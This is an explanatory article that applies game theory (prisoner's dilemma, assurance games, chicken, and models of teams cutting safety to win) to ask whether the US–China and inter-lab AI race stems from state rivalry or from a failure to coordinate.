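# Is the AI race driven by rival states or by a failure to coordinate?

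## The two views, and a test that separates them

The AI race is the competition among companies, and the governments that back them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. It is a race because developers move faster than they otherwise would in order to finish first, or at least not last. The contestants are mostly American and Chinese. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, and the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), Moonshot's model Kimi K3 almost matched the leading American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind.

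AI developers are racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the people building it think it is coming too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He and others fear an AI catastrophe that harms every developer, above all the loss of human control over AI. Yet the labs, including his own, are still working on superintelligence, even where they have paused or postponed part of the training. Much of the disagreement about what to do next stems from disagreement about why they continue.

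### Firms and states

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, identifies two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Many writers don't distinguish between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, uses a single definition of "competitive dynamics" that covers "AI developers or state-like actors".

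Firms compete for customers, investors and scarce researchers, while governments compete for military, economic or political advantage. A government can also bind all the firms under it at once, but states have no comparable authority above them. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), regulation can sometimes control a "race to the bottom", in which competitors drop safeguards to keep up with each other, but this is hard to do across borders.

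The two levels are connected because the United States races largely through private companies, and a company that dislikes a proposed rule can argue that it would help China. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, written in the months after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies and benefit China. By 2026, Altman was asking for shared standards.

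### From a model to a public dispute

The question predates the AI systems now at issue. In November 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model in which teams competing to build AI skimp on safety. Politicians took up the language of a race in 2017, when Vladimir Putin said the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China set a goal of global leadership by 2030. That November two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), described the dangers of both an actual race and talking as if there were one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise treated the "AI arms race" story as a mistaken view of the risks. Technology companies still promoted the story in newspaper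 advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and several of his competitors agreed. President Donald Trump refused the next day. China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reported. At the end of November Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published further proposals for restraint.

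### Staying ahead, or agreeing on a rule

Trump expressed the first view when he was asked whether the industry should slow down or submit to regulation. He answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The argument is roughly that advanced AI will give its first possessor a very large military and economic advantage, that the Chinese government would use that advantage badly, and that China will not stop because America does. Each month of American restraint therefore gives China a month to catch up. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance as saying that a pause for safety's sake could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

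People can hold this view and still think AI poses risks. Trump played down the warnings, but he also argued that winning would help with the risks. Anthropic, which warns about loss of control more prominently than most companies, argues in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, express the second view in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they complain of having to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In September their company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, by their account "at a real competitive cost". On this view, if people lose control of a superintelligence, it matters little who built it. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses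 New Risks* reports that some scientists fear the winner might be "rogue AI itself". A lab that slows down alone falls behind and removes only its own part of the danger, since the others continue. So each lab keeps up its pace, though it would gladly slow down if the rest did too.

Each view leads to a different policy. Holders of the first want to extend the lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. They favour few rules at home, controls on the export of advanced chips to China, and measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Holders of the second want a common rule that limits every developer at once. The most ambitious version is international. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a deal among all major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread development over perhaps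 a decade instead of a single year. A government can't fully pursue both policies, because chip controls antagonise China, whose agreement the deal needs, and a common limit would reduce the speed that the first camp regards as protection.

Amodei (2026) tries to combine the two views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" but also asks for a slower pace. These positions are consistent if democracies slow down by no more than their lead. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, tried to find out how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told her that America should first get further ahead and would then feel comfortable slowing down, but nobody she asked could say how far. If no lead is ever large enough, the combined policy becomes the same as the first.

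### Three terms

In a *coordination failure*, all parties would prefer another outcome that they could reach together, but none can reach it alone. For example, if the front row stands up at a seated concert, each row behind has to stand to see. Soon the whole hall is standing, which is more tiring than sitting and gives everyone the same view as before. Everyone would rather sit, but anyone who sits down alone can't see past the people in front.

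David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, disputes the second half of that definition. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that he told the labs to slow down if their models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If he is right, the labs can slow down whenever they like and there is no coordination failure. OpenAI's pause in September gives his view some support, since no rule required it. Its leaders reply that the pause hurt the company, and a year-long pause may ruin a company that could withstand one lasting some weeks.

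A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no party would do better by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. When everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left. The standing concert crowd is also an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be good or bad for the people in it. A lab's chief executive who calls the pace unsafe but keeps to it isn't necessarily a hypocrite, because he may be describing a bad equilibrium that his lab is in.

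A *security dilemma* is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another state less safe and provoke a response. Similarly, when one family buys a heavier car to protect its children in a crash, neighbours in lighter cars would fare a little worse in a collision with it, so they buy heavier cars too, though nobody meant any harm. States cannot easily tell whether another state is protecting itself or preparing to attack. An American lead in AI that Washington regards as insurance may look to Beijing like a means of dominating China.

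Rivalry between states can itself be a coordination failure, which complicates the choice between the two views. If both governments mainly want to be safe, each would give up some speed in return for the same from the other, and a rule could serve both. But if one wants to dominate and would refuse any such trade, their goals conflict and no rule will settle it. Much of the disagreement between the stay-ahead camp and the common-rule camp is over which of these cases describes China, and whether the same case describes the United States.

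### Why a developer hurries

A developer may hurry because a rival is close behind. The part of its hurry that comes from wanting to arrive first is the contest motive. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models it as a prize for commercial leadership that each lab is more likely to win the earlier it arrives relative to the others. Governments more often hurry because they fear what a rival would do with a head start.

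A developer would also benefit from finishing early even if it had no competitors. Revenue is worth more the sooner it arrives, though Gan sets this discount at only a quarter of a percent a month. Other private rewards are larger. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and eleven days later it announced that it was delaying the training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Investors presumably paid in part for Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, so not all of that money is a reward it would have received without them. Some rewards aren't financial. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who believes that AI will cure most major diseases has a reason to hurry even without competitors.

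There is also the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Suppose that three labs are worth 100 each. One of them can gain 5 by speeding up, but this adds three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Its own expected loss is 3, so it speeds up. The three labs' combined expected loss is 9, so a single owner of all three would have refused. Neither figure includes the public's losses, which would be far larger than the labs'. States also impose such risks on one another. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of criminals who stole cyberweapons developed by the American government and used them, harming people around the world.

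### If the rival vanished

The test is whether AI development would slow if the rival disappeared overnight. This has to be asked twice, because "the rival" can mean China or a competing domestic lab.

| Reason to hurry | If the rival state vanished | If every other developer vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival state | Pace falls | Pace falls |
| Fear of a rival firm at home | Little change | Pace falls |
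| Private rewards of arriving early | Little change | Little change |
| Danger that falls on others | Little change | Little change, unless the survivor takes over the others' business |

The last row follows from the example above. A lab whose two competitors disappear still weighs a gain of 5 against its own loss of 3, so it still speeds up. It counts the full loss of 9 only if it inherits their business and so has 300 to lose.

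The two views imply different outcomes if China left the race. Trump gave China as his reason for refusing a slowdown, so without China, American developers should slow down. On OpenAI's account they would not slow down much, because Altman still would not know what Anthropic and Google were doing. If that is correct, the American government could slow the race considerably by regulating American firms, without any treaty. A third possibility, which would count against both views, is that a lab with no competitors anywhere would move nearly as fast. A longer lead over China would not slow that lab, though a speed limit still would, as ordinary regulation of a dangerous business rather than a fix for a coordination failure.

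The test can help identify what causes the hurry, but not whether the hurry is justified. The pace might well fall if China vanished, and China might still be a good reason for it. Nobody can actually run the test, so the evidence has to come from substitutes: models such as Gan's, which removes the contest on paper and recalculates the danger; the conduct of firms and governments today; and earlier races in which the rival was missing or much weaker than people supposed. Those races also show that people respond to the rival they believe they face. In the late 1950s, American policymakers built up their missile forces to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

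## Which game the developers are playing

Whether two developers are in conflict or failing to coordinate depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists set these out in a payoff matrix, a table of what each party gets from every combination of choices. Writers on AI disagree about which matrix fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while a forum post called *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that description. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. An example with invented numbers shows how all three could be describing the same race and disagreeing only about the risk.

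### Five games from one set of payoffs

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or pause without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each gets 45. If only one races, the racer gets 100 and the pauser 10, and if both race, each gets 50, provided nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, so the payoffs from racing have to be multiplied by the chance of survival.

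Start with a 10% risk of catastrophe if one developer races and 20% if both do. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Risks of 10% and 20% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 9, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 9 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both paused. If B pauses, A gets 90 by racing and 45 by pausing. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 9 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 40 each, when they could have had 45. Mutual promises to pause don't help, because either developer would gain 45 by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. An enforced penalty of more than 45 for racing would make pausing the better choice in every case, and both developers would welcome it.

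Now raise the risks to 60% and 70%.

| Risks of 60% and 70% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 4, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 4 | 15, 15 |

In this assurance game, A has no reason to race if B pauses. But if A expects B to race, A does better to race too, for a payoff of 15 instead of 4. Both pausing and both racing are Nash equilibria, and only distrust keeps the developers in the worse one, where both race. They need reassurance, for example from inspectors who can confirm that the other developer has stopped. Penalties are unnecessary, because neither developer gains by cheating a partner who keeps to the deal.

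The game is chicken if the risk is 40% with one racer and 90% with two. It is named after the dare in which two drivers drive toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

| Risks of 40% and 90% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 6, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, 6 | 5, 5 |

In this game, A wants to race if B pauses and to pause if B races. B has the same preferences, so each tries to convince the other that it will not stop. If neither is convinced in time, both race. Reassuring a rival that you will pause backfires because it gives the rival a reason to race. With these payoffs, A pauses only if it is at least 94% sure that B is racing. A joint pause again requires enforcement, though a penalty of just over 15 would be enough.

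At very low risks, the developers don't want a joint pause at all.

| Risks of 2% and 5% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 9.8, 98 |
| **A races** | 98, 9.8 | 47.5, 47.5 |

Game theorists call this deadlock. Both developers race and prefer that to a joint pause, so by definition it isn't a coordination failure. They won't agree to slow down, because neither wants to. If the race is still too fast, that is because it harms other people, whose losses aren't in the payoff matrix, and someone acting for those people would have to impose a limit.

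Finally, suppose that one racer brings a 60% risk and two bring 95%.

| Risks of 60% and 95% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 4, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Each developer now does best by pausing, whatever the other does, so no remedy is needed. David Sacks's advice that frightened labs should slow down and stop asking for permission makes sense if this is their game, but it is poor advice in a prisoner's dilemma.

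These cases differ in how a developer responds to a rival that pauses and to one that races. If the rival pauses, the developer will race when the risk from racing alone is below 55%, because 100 times the chance of survival then exceeds 45. If the rival races, the developer will join in unless a second racer cuts the chance of survival by more than four fifths. Separately, both developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race once the risk from a joint race exceeds 10%.

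Players can cross that last line without noticing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game of many rounds in which players choose between safe and unsafe development. Each round on its own is a deadlock, because two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. But unsafe choices add to a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both would have done better by always playing safe, even though the unsafe choice still looks better in every round.

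A verbal description of a danger rarely shows which game it belongs to. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort about 1,600 entries in a catalogue of AI risks into six standard games. The model classified 604 of them as involving several parties reacting to each other, and matched each of these to three games on average. The sorting was deliberately inclusive, so this figure probably overstates the ambiguity. When the model wrote out scenarios with the consequences for each party, however, two human readers agreed on the game in 26 of 30 cases.

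### How bad it is to lose to this rival

The pauser's payoff of 10 is how much it values a world in which its rival has won. A lab that loses to a friendly competitor may keep most of its customers and license the winner's technology, so its payoff might be closer to 40. A government that expects the winner to subjugate it may value defeat far below zero, and so would rather risk the catastrophe than lose. The table shows how changing only this payoff affects each of the five games.

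| Risk if one races / both race | Losing worth 40 | Losing worth 10 | Losing worth 5 | Losing worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 5% | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 10% / 20% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% / 90% | Chicken | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% / 70% | Pausing best | Assurance game | Assurance game | Assurance game |
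| 60% / 95% | Pausing best | Pausing best | Assurance game | Assurance game |

At low risks, the rival's character doesn't change the game, because racing is so attractive that a developer would race even against a friend. At higher risks, the rival's character matters a good deal. If defeat is slightly worse, a developer that would have given way in a game of chicken will race, and one that would have paused unconditionally will pause only if its rival does. If defeat is worth less than zero, a developer will race whenever its rival does, unless catastrophe is certain.

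However, the value of losing doesn't affect what a developer does when its rival is pausing, because then it isn't losing. In the assurance game, someone who regards Chinese domination as worse than a catastrophe would still keep to a joint pause, but would need to be much surer that China was keeping to it too. With risks of 60% and 70%, A should pause if it is at least 69% confident that B will. That threshold rises to 92% if losing is worth −100 and falls to 38% if losing is worth 30. So if racing alone is already too dangerous to be tempting, hostility between the rivals is mainly an argument for stricter verification. If a developer would still be tempted to race alone, verification won't be enough.

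### What makes cooperation possible

The political scientist Robert Jervis applies the same games to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, the original assurance game. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit, and if he voices his doubt, the others become more likely to go for a rabbit too.

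Jervis argues that in both the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, states are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more from mutual hostility, gain less from exploiting a partner, lose less from being exploited, or expect the other side to cooperate. He thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island, whereas Austria, surrounded by strong powers, wanted to intervene early.

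The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about how much the loser of the race could recover. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe. People who disagree about racing China to superintelligence often disagree about this too.

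Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. It recommended building because Britain would be much worse off if Russia built alone. The claim that each month of American restraint gives China a month to catch up leaves out the same possibility. It assumes that China's choice will not depend on America's, which may be true but needs evidence.

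When each side is ready to cooperate if the other does, Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large bargain into several small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 could be one such small step, since the company stood to lose little if nobody followed. A state can also make its rival less vulnerable. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, since a side that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

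This approach has two dangers. If mutual hostility becomes too costly, the game can turn into chicken, in which a ruthless state exploits the other's wish to avoid disaster. And a government very alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as Britain did with Hitler.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma also depends on the weapons involved, and it is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Advanced AI seems to meet the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in, and the data centre that trains it looks the same either way. It is less clear whether AI meets the first. The stay-ahead camp assumes that it does, because its members expect whoever arrives first to gain a decisive advantage. Jervis's closest historical case is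 Europe before 1914, where governments prepared for quick offensive victories. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, and the powers could all have been fairly safe had they known this. So a mistaken belief in a decisive first-mover advantage can cause a race as easily as a correct one.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, apply similar reasoning to companies. They assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, and that coming first is worth a good deal, which they say may be false. A company should cooperate, on their account, if

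*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is its confidence that the other will cooperate, *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation and *d* if neither cooperates. For them cooperation means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies go on competing in other ways, but the formula works equally well for a pause.

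Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this that favour cooperation: high trust (a large *p*), shared upside (a large *a*), low exposure (a *b* that isn't too bad), low advantage (a small *c*) and shared downside (a small *d*). The assurance game above, with its required confidence of 69%, gives a sense of how much such factors matter. Raising the value of a joint pause from 45 to 50 lowers the required confidence to 52%. Cutting the lone racer's payoff from 40 to 30 instead, perhaps by denying it customers, lowers it to 42%. Neither change would help in the prisoner's dilemma, where no level of trust makes pausing worthwhile until somebody halves the gain from racing alone. Askell and colleagues note that, in general, whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

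Companies can partly build trust themselves. A company that shows what it is doing gives others a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it a reason to continue, though distrust can spread in the same way. Companies also have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues note that if AI advances very fast, the companies may get only one round. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a game played over time and find that only racing can last when the danger is low, only restraint can last when it is high, and either can last in between.

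### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

A catastrophe was worth 0 in the worked example, which may be about right for a company, since it can't lose more than everything it has. A government is responsible for a whole population and may set the value much lower. If a catastrophe counts as −500, the modest risks of 10% and 20% are enough to make pausing best for each side. Companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while their governments, using the same estimate of the risk, have no reason to race.

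*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this cost to answer the objection that a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless because each state would gain by continuing alone. In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that wins after pausing faces no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner takes all, *W* is 1 and defeat is worth nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*.

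Who wins depends on the gap in capability and on a quantity σ that they call technological uncertainty. When σ is 0.1, a state that races against an equally capable rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the rival pauses. Pausing is the best answer to a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

where *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both do the same thing. Pausing is the best answer even to a racing rival if

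*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1

For two equally capable states, *q* is one half and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | A joint pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing is best in any case if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold both states race, in what Roussel and colleagues call the world of preemption. Between the thresholds they are in an assurance game, and above the higher one both pause. In the first row, a joint pause becomes stable when the gap between defeat and losing control of AI is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. That threshold isn't high for a government that takes extinction seriously. But a government that considers defeat nearly as bad as losing control has a *C* close to zero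 and will race.

Suppose that in this model the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both states do the same thing. The leader will then pause even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. This partly supports the argument in Washington that America would feel comfortable slowing down with a longer lead, but it also suggests that China would be less inclined to join in.

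Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The game has only two players and one move, each state is treated as a single decision-maker, and the race ends when somebody wins. Two other features of the formulas also matter for the conclusion. One state always ends up with superintelligence, even if both pause, so what they call a moratorium is closer to a careful race than to a ban. They also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. If superintelligence might never work, the prize should shrink as well.

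The model cannot establish how large *C* is. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see it as large, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley in 2023. This evidence shows growing worry, but governments can sign a declaration without giving anything up. Four months after the paper appeared, Trump refused a slowdown. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its central result, that self-interest favours a pause if *C* is large enough, is still hard to dispute. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

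### Different estimates, different games

The two sides don't see the same risk, though all of these matrices assume they do. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those answers concern AI in general rather than a race, but 10% is also the risk from a joint race at which the game in the worked example changes from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers whose estimates differ by a few percentage points could therefore disagree about whether there is any coordination failure to solve.

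Suppose that A puts the risks at 10% and 20%, while B puts them at 60% and 70%. A thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. B thinks it is in an assurance game and would pause if A did, but it can see that A won't, so it joins a race that it considers 70% likely to end in catastrophe. B cannot solve this by promising to pause, since A would race even if it believed the promise. If B instead puts the risks at 60% and 95%, it pauses whatever A does, and A, the less worried developer, races alone. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that when less cautious companies see little danger in getting ahead, cautious ones have more reason to fear that others won't reciprocate their restraint.

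Neither developer can easily find out what the other believes. In all five games, A is better off if B pauses. A therefore has a reason to emphasize the danger and say it is willing to stop, whether or not it means it, and B has a reason to doubt what A says. Evidence about the size of the risk would be more useful than such statements if both sides accepted it, but it would not always lead them to pause. If the evidence showed that the risk was 2%, a developer that had been ready to pause would have good reason to race.

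## How competition reduces spending on safety

In the games described so far, a developer either races or pauses. In practice, it can also stay in the race and spend less on safety, for example by shortening its tests or moving researchers from safety work to the next model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models that choice, and several later papers build on it.

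### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

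A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the entire skill gap between the best and worst possible teams if μ is 1, but only a tenth of that gap if μ is 10.

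If two teams, A and B, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1 are both completely safe, and neither knows how capable it is, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If A cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.54. But B has the same reason to cut. Once both are at 0.9, their chances are even again, each has an expected payoff of only 0.45, and the risk of disaster is 10%. Each would still gain by cutting further. They stop at 0.5, where a cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. By then, each team's expected payoff is half what it was when both were completely safe, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

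The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from one more small cut, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the gain is ε × *se*/μ. The loss is ε/2, because the extra danger matters only in the half of cases in which the team wins. The two are equal when

*s* = μ / (2*e*)

With *n* teams, *s* is μ/(*en*) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that number is negative.

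If each of two teams knows its own capability but not the other's, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore choose less safety. They seldom win, so they lose little by making their own victory more dangerous.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the other team. The laggard can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose safety up to that level without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. If its lead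 is at least *e*, it can be completely safe.

Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| μ | Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
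| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages are useful for seeing whether the risk rises or falls when something about the race changes. They aren't forecasts, since nobody knows what μ or *e* is for AI.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Adding teams usually raises the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, so adding teams makes a reckless winner less likely. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

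Rivalry between states enters the model through enmity, which measures how bad it would be to lose to a particular rival and doesn't have to involve hatred. More enmity raises the danger in all three columns. It might be 0.3 for a lab with a friendly competitor and close to 1 for a government that fears subjugation. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which losing would be worse than a disaster.

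Suppose that one Chinese and four American labs are racing with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and that none knows its capability. The risk is 80%. If the Chinese lab drops out, the risk falls only to 75%, because the other four are still racing with the same enmity. If enmity among them also halves, the risk falls to 50%, and if it falls to a quarter of its original level, the risk falls to zero. The effect of removing China therefore depends mostly on how the American labs feel about losing to each other. The model doesn't show whether those feelings would change, because it gives every team the same enmity toward every other, so an American lab can't fear losing to DeepSeek more than losing to Google.

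Some danger can remain even without enmity. When two teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 1, the formula gives a 33% risk at *e* = 0. Each team would be content to see the other win safely, but it expects a weaker team to take fewer precautions, so it reduces its own just enough to stay ahead. Complete safety is also an equilibrium at zero enmity, and both teams would prefer it. The remaining danger is therefore a coordination failure, as in the assurance game, with no conflict of interest.

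The third result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and at high enmity it is most dangerous when they know everyone's. With private information, where each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means that every team must be weak. With public information, it only requires the top two teams to be close, which is much more likely. When μ and enmity are both low, private information is more dangerous than public, as the first row of the table shows.

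In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to their model's state of ignorance, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Today, labs can test each other's models as soon as they are released, and ChinaTalk can estimate the gap between China and the United States in months. If the 2013 model is right that such information increases risk, the race has become more dangerous for that reason alone.

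Real developers differ from these teams in at least two ways. The teams set their level of safety once and can't change it, whereas a lab that discovers a problem can stop and spend more on safety, as OpenAI did in September 2026. The teams can also always choose complete safety if they accept a lower score. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe, real developers don't have that option, and ending the competition would not by itself remove the danger.

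### What luck does to the information result

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score 0.5 higher than its rival's, a state has a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 6. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a given cut in safety then buys more chance of winning.

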